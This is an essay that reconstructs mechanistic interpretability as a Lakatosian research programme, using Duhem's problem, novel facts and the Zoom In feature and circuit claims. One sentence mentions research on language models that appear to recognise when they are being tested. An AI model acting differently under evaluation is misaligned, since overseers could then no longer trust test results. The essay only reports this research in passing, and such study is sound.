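# Mechanistic interpretability as a Lakatosian research programme

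## What is a research programme, and what does mechanistic interpretability study?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a network until its outputs match a large set of examples, and no programmer writes down the resulting rules. Researchers try to recover those rules from the numbers, roughly as an engineer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code. They have changed their tools several times. Early work looked at single neurons, and later work looked at the entries of large learned dictionaries, then at diagrams that trace how such entries influence one another.

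When scientists change their tools after a disappointment, they may have expected it and planned the change, or they may be patching a favoured idea to keep it alive. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) worked out criteria for telling these apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his methodology as a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of separating science from non-science. A research programme, in Lakatos's sense, is a series of theories that share a protected hard core and a plan for developing it. He appraised programmes by the new facts they predict. His examples came from physics and chemistry, and applying his criteria to neural networks takes some interpretation, partly because his followers never agreed on what a new fact is.

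### The Duhem problem

Popper wanted scientists to say in advance which observations would refute their theory. The logic looks simple: the theory implies an observation, the observation fails to appear, so the theory is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem saw a catch. A theory of any ambition implies nothing observable by itself. To predict where a planet will stand on a given night, an astronomer needs the laws of motion and gravitation, but she also needs the planet's present position and speed, the masses of its neighbours, a theory of how her telescope bends light, and the assumption that nothing else is pulling on the planet. If C stands for the central theory, A₁ to Aₙ for these auxiliary hypotheses and O for the expected observation, then the prediction has the form

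(C and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

When O fails, all that follows is

not (C and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ).

At least one item on the list is false, and logic does not single it out.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gave the example of a radio star with orbiting satellites. The observatory at Jodrell Bank measures the satellites' positions, and the positions contradict the best available theory of gravitation. An astronomer could conclude that the theory of gravitation is wrong. She could equally conclude that the error is in the theory of radio-optics, which was used to convert the antenna's signals into positions. Which theory she rejects depends on which one she treats as background knowledge.

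Duhem's answer was that physicists give up a theory when it has needed so many repairs that it is no longer simple. Lakatos objected, in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), that this leaves the decision to taste and fashion. He proposed that scientists may try replacing any item on the list, including the central theory, and should keep the replacement that adds the most new and confirmed content, rather than try to decide immediately which hypothesis is false. To appraise a theory, one therefore has to look at the series it belongs to and at what each version added to the one before.

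### Hard core, protective belt and the two heuristics

In his lectures Lakatos used to tell a story about an imaginary planet. An astronomer computes the orbit of a planet p from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, which Lakatos labels C, and a first set of auxiliary hypotheses, B₁, about the bodies present and the instruments in use. The planet strays from that orbit. She keeps C but replaces B₁ with B₂, which says that a small unseen planet, p′, is pulling p off course. B₂ includes the mass and orbit of p′, so astronomers can work out where to point a bigger telescope. The telescope shows nothing. She then proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides p′ (B₃), computes where the cloud must be, and asks for a satellite to look for it. The satellite records no cloud, so she proposes that the theory behind its instruments is at fault (B₄); in the 1970 version, a magnetic field has disturbed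 them.

In this story, C is the hard core, the claims that scientists in a programme do not let a failed prediction count against. The hypotheses B₁ to B₄ are successive versions of the protective belt, the auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to observations and that scientists change when a prediction fails. The negative heuristic is the rule of blaming the belt, never the core, for a failed prediction. On Lakatos's account, Newton's laws are irrefutable because the people who work with them have decided to treat them that way, not because of their logical form. He added in a footnote that a hard core forms slowly, by trial and error.

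Lakatos gave the story two endings. In the 1970 essay he first uses it to show that even Newton's theory rules out no observation by itself, and the astronomers either keep inventing hypotheses or let the matter be forgotten in old journals. In the 1968 paper the same manoeuvres count as an outstanding success, because one of the added hypotheses may eventually prove right. So a stubborn defence of the core is a fault only if it produces no results.

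A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each theory keeps the successes of the previous one and also predicts something new. It is empirically progressive if observation or experiment confirms some of these new predictions. A series that fails either test is degenerating. Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only occasionally, because a good programme may go through a long run of apparent refutations.

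Halley's comet illustrates both kinds of progress. In 1705 Edmond Halley argued that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body on a long closed orbit, and that it would return around the end of 1758. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut later calculated how much the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in the middle of April 1759, give or take a month. Without Newton's theory, nobody had grounds for predicting a date. An amateur astronomer in Saxony sighted the comet on Christmas Day 1758, and it passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759.

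Clairaut's correction also shows the fourth of Lakatos's concepts, the positive heuristic. This is the programme's partly unstated plan for what to tackle next and how to change the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. His third law rules this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both bodies circle their common centre of gravity. Next he added more planets, without forces between them. Then he replaced the points with balls, and the difficult mathematics delayed the publication of his *Principia* by more than a decade. He went on to add spin, the pulls between planets, and finally planets that bulge. No awkward observation forced the early steps. Lakatos calls such intermediate versions models, meaning that scientists know from the outset that they will have to replace them, and roughly how.

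A less straightforward case is William Prout's claim in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed the methods of purification and spent decades improving analytical chemistry in the hope of removing the anomaly. Most of a century passed before Ernest Rutherford's school resolved it by giving up the unquestioned assumption that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave alike in chemical reactions. Prout's core claim was approximately right, and the chemical methods were at fault.

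Lakatos did not think that degeneration alone is enough reason to abandon a programme. In his view, scientists have an objective reason to drop one when a rival explains everything it explained and also predicts more, and until then a young programme deserves lenient treatment. His histories of science are what he called rational reconstructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these present an episode as a series of reasonable responses to the problems the scientists faced. The actual events may have been different. Lakatos admits in a footnote, for example, that Prout never fought an ocean of anomalies, but denied that there were any and insisted that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36.

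### Three senses of "ad hoc"

Scientists often dismiss a repair to a theory as ad hoc, meaning somebody made it up for the occasion. Lakatos distinguished three complaints that people make with this phrase.

A change is ad hoc in the first sense if it predicts nothing new. Lakatos's example is Galileo's theory that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing beyond what the theories it was supposed to improve on already ruled out. A change is ad hoc in the second sense if it makes new predictions but tests confirm none of them. An example is the theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed in 1924, because experiments refuted all of its new predictions.

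Good philosophers have confused the two senses of "ad hoc". George FitzGerald suggested that bodies shrink slightly along the direction in which they move through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Popper took this hypothesis for an untestable excuse, which would make it ad hoc in the first sense. But as Lakatos points out in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, three experimenters tested it and refuted it. It was therefore ad hoc only in the second sense, which implies that FitzGerald had risked being proved wrong.

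The third sense depends on where a change comes from. A scientist could add to her theory an unrelated hypothesis that happens to be testable and true. The enlarged theory would predict more than the old one, and tests would confirm some of the new predictions, so the change would not be ad hoc in either of the first two senses. But nobody would call it an advance in the theory. Lakatos therefore required changes to the belt to follow from the programme's positive heuristic. A change that does not is ad hoc in the third sense, however well it does in tests. He suspected that much theorising in psychology was of this type, and cited the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had noticed that better data usually make tests harder to pass for theories in physics but easier for theories in psychology.

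Some philosophers would drop the term "ad hoc." *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) reviews several attempts to define it and concludes that scientists apply it by aesthetic instinct, and that later data can make an ad hoc hypothesis respectable, which leaves the label without meaning. Later data can change the judgment in Lakatos's second sense. A hypothesis may be ad hoc in 1900 but not in 1910, once one of its predictions has come true. This seems a reason to date the judgment rather than abandon it. Judgments in the other two senses are more stable because they depend on what a hypothesis implies and on what plan existed when somebody proposed it.

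### What counts as a novel fact?

All of this depends on what counts as a new fact, and Lakatos was not consistent about that. The orbit of Mercury is the standard test case for whether a fact that was already known can support a new theory. Mercury's closest point to the Sun, its perihelion, shifts forward slightly with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of the shift but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had known of this discrepancy since 1859. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing amount from his general theory of relativity.

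Lakatos's 1970 essay, in Lakatos and Musgrave, is inconsistent about whether a known fact can count as novel. He first defines novel facts as those that the earlier theory made improbable or even forbade, and a footnote allows "prediction" to cover facts already on record. Mercury's motion counts as novel under this definition, since Newton's theory together with the known conditions excluded it. Two pages later, a novel fact is one that is "hitherto unexpected", and empirical progress means actually discovering something, which rules Mercury out. Lakatos later loosens the rule and says that a newly interpreted fact should count as a new one. His example is Balmer's formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, which spectroscopists already knew when Niels Bohr derived it from a theory of the atom. Bohr's theory reinterpreted Balmer's regularity among lines of light as a regularity among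 the energy levels of an electron.

Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar thought the loosened rule far too generous. Carrier (1988), in *On Novel Facts*, reports his objection that any new theory changes the connections between its concepts and the world, so almost everything it implies could count as newly interpreted. In 1973 Zahar proposed a different test, under which a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it did not belong to the problem situation that governed the hypothesis's construction. John Worrall later summarised this as "one can't use the same fact twice", once to build a theory and once to support it. Under this test the date of discovery doesn't matter. Zahar concluded that Mercury's orbit does support general relativity, reasoning that Einstein had not been trying to explain it and got the result unexpectedly.

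That ruling depends on a doubtful claim about what Einstein was thinking. At the end of 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to account for Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravitation. In 1913 he and Michele Besso used Mercury to check an earlier version of the theory, which yielded only 18 arcseconds. One can still argue that other considerations shaped the final equations, but then how strongly an astronomical measurement supports the theory depends on how one reads some letters and notebooks.

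Alan Musgrave had made the general objection in 1974. On Zahar's test, if two scientists reached the same theory with the same evidence but started from different puzzles, the theory would have more support for one than for the other. Carrier presses this further with the case of Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion. Historians have variously traced the theory's origin to an article on burning sulphur and phosphorus, the puzzle of diamonds that disappear when heated, the fizzing of metal ores as they give off gas, a theory of the gaseous state, the nature of acids, or the weight metals gain when they burn. Under Zahar's test, a different item would drop off the list of evidence for the theory depending on which account is right, so chemists could not settle what supports the theory until historians agreed on its origin.

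In 1982, Michael Gardner suggested the simpler rule that a fact is novel if the person who built the theory did not know of it. Mercury's orbit would then not count as a novel fact for Einstein's theory, since Einstein knew about it. Carrier replies that this rule rewards ignorance, because if two people proposed the same hypothesis on the same evidence, the one who had read less would deserve more credit.

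Worrall's solution, from 1978, was to keep Zahar's idea but remove its reference to the scientist's psychology. He asks whether the programme's objective heuristic, its publicly available research strategy, leads to the hypothesis, or whether someone could only have derived the hypothesis from the result. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit clearly passes this test. His equations contain no constant that he had to set by looking at the orbit, so the 43 arcseconds follow whatever he may have hoped for in 1907. By contrast, the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed in 1894 that gravity falls off with the distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall chose the extra digits because they give the right answer for Mercury, so Mercury's orbit does not support his law. Carrier grants that the criterion works for adjustable numbers like Hall's and for facts that nobody knew beforehand,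 but he doubts that it settles the many cases in between, where a theory explains known facts without such obvious fitting.

Carrier therefore drops the question of origins. On his proposal, a hypothesis explains a fact in a way that is not ad hoc if it also explains at least one further, independent fact that the rival theory either gets wrong or does not cover. For general relativity, the further fact is the bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919. By this standard, Mercury's orbit alone would not have been enough in 1915, and Einstein's notebooks are irrelevant. The proposal requires a criterion for when two facts are distinct. Carrier counts a lawful connection between two measurable quantities as one fact, so repeating a measurement adds nothing to the count. Lakatos similarly remarks that someone who knows swan A is white and then checks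 swan B has not discovered a new fact in the relevant sense.

### Four questions for a change of method

Lakatos's definitions and his critics' responses to them reduce to four questions that we can ask about any change of method, though Lakatos himself left no such checklist.

1. What failure prompted the change?
2. Does an earlier document already name it?
3. What does the new version predict that the old one did not?
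4. Has anyone confirmed any of that, by facts that played no part in building it?

The first question identifies what prompted the change. Sometimes no failure did, which doesn't count against a programme, since Newton replaced his early models with better ones before any observation contradicted them. The second question tests for the third sense of ad hoc, and it requires a dated text as evidence. This is stricter than Lakatos, who wrote that Newton had "no doubt" foreseen most of his later puzzles, a kind of claim that is easy to make in hindsight. But researchers do not publish all their plans, so the lack of a document shows only that a plan is unproven. The third question tests for the first sense of ad hoc, and the fourth tests for the second, using Worrall's version of novelty. What matters is whether the method or its settings depended on the fact, which can usually be determined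 from a published procedure without private records.

Clairaut's work on the comet was a progressive change on every count. The gaps between the comet's earlier returns had differed by more than a year, which a simple closed orbit does not allow. Newton had planned from early on to account for the pull of one planet on another, and extending this to a comet was natural. Clairaut's calculation predicted a date for the next return that the old one could not, and the comet arrived within about a month of it.

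In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier explained Mercury's odd motion by proposing a small undiscovered planet, later named Vulcan, inside its orbit. The proposal followed the programme's plan, and the same reasoning had led Le Verrier to Neptune thirteen years earlier. It also made a definite prediction, but astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and did not find it. Vulcan was therefore ad hoc in the second sense but not in the other two, a distinction that is lost if we just call it "ad hoc". The case also shows that a hypothesis can follow a programme's plan and still fail.

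### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

An artificial neuron is a short formula. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and in the commonest version replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result a is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. Their activations, listed in order, form the activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in this activation space is a fixed mixture of neurons, for instance two parts of the first to one part of the second. Each neuron's axis is one such direction, but there are infinitely many others.

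Large language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Two kinds of layer alternate, each adding to this vector. Attention layers, which consist of several attention heads, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain neurons much like the one above, often with a smoother function in place of the cut at zero. The model uses the final vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

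A toy network is enough to show the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose that it has to guess what follows the word "bank". It has two inputs: r is 1 if the text mentions a river and 0 if not, and m does the same for money. It has two neurons in the middle and two outputs:

- h₁ = max(0, 2r + m) and h₂ = max(0, r + 2m)
- "water" score = max(0, 2h₁ − h₂) and "loan" score = max(0, 2h₂ − h₁)

| The text mentions | h₁ | h₂ | "water" | "loan" |
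|---|---|---|---|---|
| a river | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| money | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The outputs are right in every row, but the middle neurons are hard to interpret one at a time because each responds to both rivers and money. Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties of the input are called polysemantic. The two properties can still be told apart in the activation vector as a whole, because rivers always add (2, 1) to it and money always adds (1, 2). Each property therefore has its own direction. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, as this one represents rivers.

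The weights show how the network uses its features. The "water" output multiplies the vector by (2, −1). For the river direction this gives 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, and for the money direction 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so the money part cancels. The output therefore reads with a different direction from the one that rivers write to, which is easy to overlook in larger networks. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections through which they carry out a computation. Here the circuit for "water" runs from the river input through both neurons to the output, and one can check it by hand.

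To find out whether a proposed feature affects a network's output, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and observing the result. For a text about a river, the toy network's vector is (2, 1). Setting the first neuron to zero changes the vector to (0, 1), which lowers the "water" score to 0 but raises the "loan" score from 0 to 2, although the text doesn't mention money. Subtracting the river direction instead gives (0, 0), and both scores are 0, as they would be for a text that mentions neither rivers nor money. Adding the money direction to the original vector gives (3, 3), and the network behaves as if the text had mentioned both. In this network, interventions on directions have the effects one would expect from their labels, unlike interventions on neurons.

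The toy example makes the method look easier than it is, because its inputs were labelled and its weights were chosen for tidiness. In a trained language model, the vectors have thousands of entries, and nobody has a list of the features or even an agreed definition of a feature. Researchers rely on several broad claims instead. The decomposability thesis is that a trained network can be broken down into parts whose roles and interactions people can understand. The linear representation hypothesis is that features correspond to directions, as rivers and money do in the toy example. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

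Three tools matter most for the history. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt, how much each latent influenced other latents and the output.

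The Duhem problem arises again with these tools. Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on French text and adds its direction to a model's activations, expecting the model to switch to French, but it continues in English. The model may have no separable feature for French, or it may have one that isn't a direction. The feature may be a direction, but the autoencoder may have learned a slightly different one. The push may have been too weak, or so strong that it produced activations no real text would produce. Later layers may have cancelled the change. Or the latent may track French input and have no effect on the output language. The first two explanations concern the large claims about how networks work, while the rest concern tools and settings, as the dust cloud and the satellite's instruments did for the Newtonian astronomer.

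## How can one tell which claims the field treats as beyond refutation?

Newton's hard core is easy to identify because he published it as three laws of motion and a law of gravitation. Mechanistic interpretability has no such list, though *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) comes close with its Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The field's work would make little sense if this were false. But researchers might still give up the claim after enough bad results, and only their reactions to such results can show whether they protect it from refutation.

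Nobody seems to have published a reconstruction of the field in Lakatos's terms. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), cites his work but is about what makes an explanation good.

### Three tests

Lakatos gave no procedure for finding a hard core, but we can derive three tests from his definitions.

1. Survival: the claim stays in place when the methods change.
2. Blame: when a prediction fails, researchers hold something else responsible.
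3. Exit: colleagues regard a researcher who gives the claim up as having left the programme.

The survival test follows from the idea of a series of theories. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) identifies the hard core with the assumptions that all theories in the series share. The evidence would be papers from before and after a change of method that state the claim or rely on it in their arguments. This test is easy to pass. The claim that a network's weights and inputs determine its outputs has survived every change of method, but nobody has to protect it because nobody doubts it. An idea may also persist because it guides the work. Lakatos mentions the idea that planets are essentially gravitating spinning tops, which summed up Newton's positive heuristic. Newtonians never held to it rigidly, and Lakatos kept it separate from the hard core.

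The blame test can be applied only to failures that were published with an explanation of what went wrong. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, tells how Newton visited John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, in September 1694, while working on his theory of the Moon. Some of Flamsteed's data contradicted the theory. Newton told him to reinterpret them and explained exactly how, and Flamsteed did so. The equivalent in interpretability would be a published experiment in which a method fails and the researchers blame the training data or the size of the dictionary. A single case proves little, since the data may really have been at fault. A pattern across several groups would be better evidence, especially if the core claim was an obvious possible cause each time and nobody questioned it.

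Lakatos's remarks on Descartes illustrate the exit test. Cartesian physics held that the universe is a huge clockwork in which bodies move only when something pushes them. This discouraged work on theories like Newton's, in which the Sun pulls on planets across empty space. A physicist who accepted such a pull had stopped being a Cartesian. For interpretability, the evidence would be definitions of the field, statements by people who have changed their minds, and their colleagues' reactions. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) blame the field's lack of results on "a flawed foundational assumption" and reject the field along with the assumption. But critics may be wrong about what researchers in the field are committed to. In the forum discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one commenter expects the strong form of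 the linear representation hypothesis to be simply false. If researchers can hold that view and carry on as before, the strong form is not in the core.

Hard cores form slowly, so a judgement that a claim belongs to the core should also say what period it covers. Researchers may treat a claim as an open question in one year and protect it a few years later. Lakatos also thought that a core might have to be abandoned once its programme stops anticipating new facts. Because the field is young, we should expect some claims to pass one or two of the tests and fail the rest.

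### A precedent from neuroscience

The closest precedent is *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), in which Doerig, Sommers and colleagues reconstruct a neighbouring field that they work in. They call it neuroconnectionism, the practice of modelling the brain with artificial neural networks. Critics had argued that the evidence already refutes such models. For example, small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it but do not fool people in the same way. Doerig and colleagues' reply illustrates the blame test. They attribute the failure to current models, which they say must lack some mechanism that makes human vision more robust, and argue that researchers can use the failure to decide where to look next.

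They formulate the core as the claim that modelling with artificial neural networks is the best way to understand the brain's computations, representations and learning. Researchers define each model by its architecture, input data, training objective and learning rule. The belt consists of more specific hypotheses, for example that convolutional networks, which detect the same patterns everywhere in an image, are good models of human vision.

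Their case for calling the programme "highly progressive" rests largely on the history of vision models. An early model, HMAX, reproduced how cells in a high-level visual area are tuned, but not the area's broad patterns of activity, and it could not recognise objects in natural photographs. Convolutional networks trained on large photo collections could recognise such objects, and their layers matched activity along the visual pathway. Critics then pointed out that these networks need far more labelled examples than people do and do not reproduce how neural responses change over time. Researchers added feedback connections, which reproduced the timing, and found that networks trained without labels match brain data about as well as those trained with them.

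The repairs deserve less credit if researchers tuned the new connections to the timing data they were supposed to explain. A study of macaque monkeys by Bao and colleagues, which Doerig and colleagues also describe, is better evidence. Parts of the monkeys' object-recognition area had no known preference for any kind of object. Bao and colleagues took a network trained to classify objects and reduced the activity of its late layers to a few dimensions. The cells' responses lined up with these dimensions, even in those parts. The network had not been fitted to the cells, so the result looks like a novel fact in Worrall's sense.

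The same paper also reports that around 2014, networks that did better on engineering benchmarks were also better at predicting brain activity. This no longer holds for more recent architectures, and agreement with the brain has been falling by a measure that takes the visual system's hierarchy into account. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the field needs its own models and metrics, which again places the fault in the protective belt.

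It is hard to see what could count against a core like this one. Doerig and colleagues describe artificial neural networks as a "computational language" in which scientists can express falsifiable theories of the brain, but refuting a theory does not refute the language used to express it. Universal approximation theorems also show that, under broad conditions, a large enough network can approximate almost any function as closely as one likes. Doerig and colleagues use this against critics who say that human thought manipulates symbols, since a network could implement the symbols. They could give the same answer whatever the brain turned out to compute. Newton's laws, by contrast, rule out most orbits when combined with a list of bodies and their masses.

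The best defence is probably that the core is a comparative claim. If it holds that these networks are the *best* way to understand the brain, a rival that predicts more could replace it. But if the core is only that claim, most of the credit for successes like Bao's belongs to the protective belt.

Mechanistic interpretability could easily end up with a core that no evidence could refute. Given enough directions, anyone can write any activation vector as a sum of them, whatever the network is doing. The claim that activations decompose into directions is therefore empty unless it adds something that could be false, such as that people can understand the parts, or that changing one part has the effect one would expect from its label.

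### Paradigms, waves and a crisis

People who apply the philosophy of science to mechanistic interpretability have usually turned to Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm in Kuhn's sense is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Scientists solve puzzles within it until too many anomalies accumulate and cause a crisis, in which they debate fundamentals and eventually settle on a new paradigm. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) says that Lakatos's hard core corresponds to Kuhn's paradigm. That is roughly right, though a paradigm also includes methods and standards that need not belong to a core.

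Researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet settled on a framework. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that it never was, because it inherited almost everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the older tradition of explaining the mind with networks of simple units). It took from them the ideas that networks represent things, that representations can be spread over many neurons and added together linearly, and that they form hierarchies. It also took methods from them. The search for inputs that most excite a neuron goes back to experiments by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1959, and switching off part of a network resembles cooling a patch of brain. The typical discoveries are similar too, since neuroscientists reported a Jennifer Aniston neuron in 2005 and interpretability researchers reported a Donald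 Trump neuron in 2021.

Sharkey distinguishes two smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within this inherited one. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that neural networks contained any understandable structure, so simply showing some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought this wave into crisis. Sharkey finds that odd, because neuroscientists had known about such neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps since 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition and soon adopted sparse autoencoders, a version of a technique that neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. He thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025. His reasons include the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature and mixed results on practical tasks. He suggests a possible solution, parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead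 of its activations.

Sharkey admits that much of this is subjective. He says the field could fairly be called pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* presents his analysis as an example of what philosophy can do for AI research, and it also keeps to Kuhn's framework.

An earlier forum post by another researcher argued that the field lacks good paradigms. It rated the mathematical description of how a transformer works as rigorous but too low-level, like using chemistry to answer questions about biology, and the linear representation hypothesis and superposition as not rigorous enough. One complaint was that the linear representation hypothesis predicts little in advance. If a search for a linear representation fails, the dataset, the model or the hypothesis could be responsible. This is Duhem's problem again, and it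 bears on the blame test because people can protect a claim without meaning to if no failure clearly points to it.

In the comments on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai copied out part of the case for parameter decomposition, changed "parameter" to "activation", and found that it still seemed to work. He asked why decomposing parameters would be so fundamentally different. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave, and that it keeps most of the second wave's ideas. Shai also asked what an ordinary researcher should do differently depending on whether the field has a paradigm. Sharkey was not sure that the question had much bearing on action. Shai suspected that many people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mean that the field has no good paradigm at the moment, in which case the two sides disagree much less than it seems.

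A Lakatosian would ask what each change predicted and whether that came true, so the judgment would depend less on the mood of the field. Sharkey dates the second crisis partly by "the feeling I get in the last few months", but feelings can be more optimistic or pessimistic than the evidence warrants. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes great excitement about sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024, followed by what its author considers an overcorrection. To settle who is right, we would need to know what people expected sparse autoencoders to deliver and how far they delivered it.

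The same applies to the end of the first crisis. Sharkey notes that polysemantic neurons are a natural consequence of superposition. But superposition was meant to explain those neurons, so a Lakatosian would ask what else it predicted. Lakatos's criteria also have limits. *String Theory and General Methodology* points out that they allow a scientist to defend as rational either staying with a troubled programme or leaving it. They are for judging what a programme has achieved so far, and they give little guidance on what to work on next.

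### Hindsight and shared instruments

Anyone who reconstructs the field today already knows which of its ideas lasted, and could easily call those the hard core and then claim that the core survived every change of method. This is harder to do with some programmes. According to *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024), the hard core of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, consists of the postulates from which its measure of consciousness is derived. Its proponents have published those postulates, so critics can check them against later versions.

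Lakatos's own views make it harder to tell which claims a field treats as beyond refutation, because he held that scientists leave many premises unwritten and that criticism creates the deductive structure of a theory instead of finding it. Motterlini (2001) traces his idea of rational reconstruction to a mixture of Popper and Hegel, and argues that the resulting tension cannot be resolved. Popper wanted standards that scientists could apply in advance, whereas Hegel thought that philosophy understands history only afterwards.

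This objection seems decisive against the survival test used alone, but it has less force against the other two tests if the evidence comes from texts written at the time. A discussion section from 2023 shows what researchers blamed then, and nobody can change it to fit a later story. A reconstruction of mechanistic interpretability also has to allow that the field may have no core. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) considers a series of theories that change the laws of motion or gravity to do without dark matter, and remarks that one may dispute whether the series forms a Lakatosian programme at all.

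Shared tools may also hold the field together. Biologists who use the same microscope need not share a theory. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field's name sometimes refers to a community with its own culture. Someone could presumably stay in such a community after giving up any particular claim about neural networks.

Lakatos places theories of instruments in the protective belt. In his planet story, the astronomer may turn to a radio telescope, and he then also relies on a theory of how it works, perhaps a poorly developed one. Sparse autoencoders similarly come with the assumption that activations really do consist of a few directions at a time. A researcher who interprets their output relies on this assumption whether or not she believes it. Shared tools therefore show that researchers share part of a belt.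 To establish a core, one would have to find claims that researchers keep when they change tools.

Neel Nanda's change of course shows how difficult it can be to identify the programme's core claims. His team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes a study of how models behave when they appear to recognise that they are being tested. He says that the field's traditional ambition of near-complete reverse engineering was useless there, and that subtracting the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts worked. He has given up the ambition but still calls his work interpretability. Perhaps near-complete understanding was never part of the programme's core, or perhaps he has left the programme and kept the name. His subtraction still treats a direction in activation space as meaningful,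 so he has kept at least one of the older ideas after moving on from both near-complete reverse engineering and sparse autoencoders.

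## Is it a core assumption that networks break down into features and circuits?

The obvious place to look for a hard core is the essay that gave the field much of its vocabulary. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
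2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks (universality).

The team, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and took most of its examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It modelled its list on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team called its own claims speculative, and meant them both as statements of fact about networks and as advice on useful ways to understand them. Experiments can refute a statement of fact, but such advice is closer to what Lakatos called a heuristic.

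Some of their best evidence concerned neurons that respond to curves. When they optimised an image to excite such a neuron, the image filled with curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph that excited it, the neuron's activation faded and the detector for the next orientation became active. They also inferred a method for detecting curves from the weights and set new weights by hand to implement it. The resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This last test would be hard to pass by luck, but it covers only one family of neurons in an early layer, and the team admitted that it did not know what many of the smaller weights were doing.

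The first two claims combine a weaker idea with a much stronger one. The weaker idea is the decomposability thesis, that a network can be broken down into parts whose roles and interactions people can understand. The stronger idea adds that features are the fundamental units and that there is only one correct set of them. I will call these the thin and thick theses. Olah and colleagues do not separate them, and they never say outright that there is only one correct set, though their phrase "fundamental unit" suggests it.

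### How the thin thesis outlived the neuron

In 2020 neurons were the natural candidates for a network's parts, but one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property, and found that images optimised for the neuron simply contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Neurons like this are a serious problem for tracing circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

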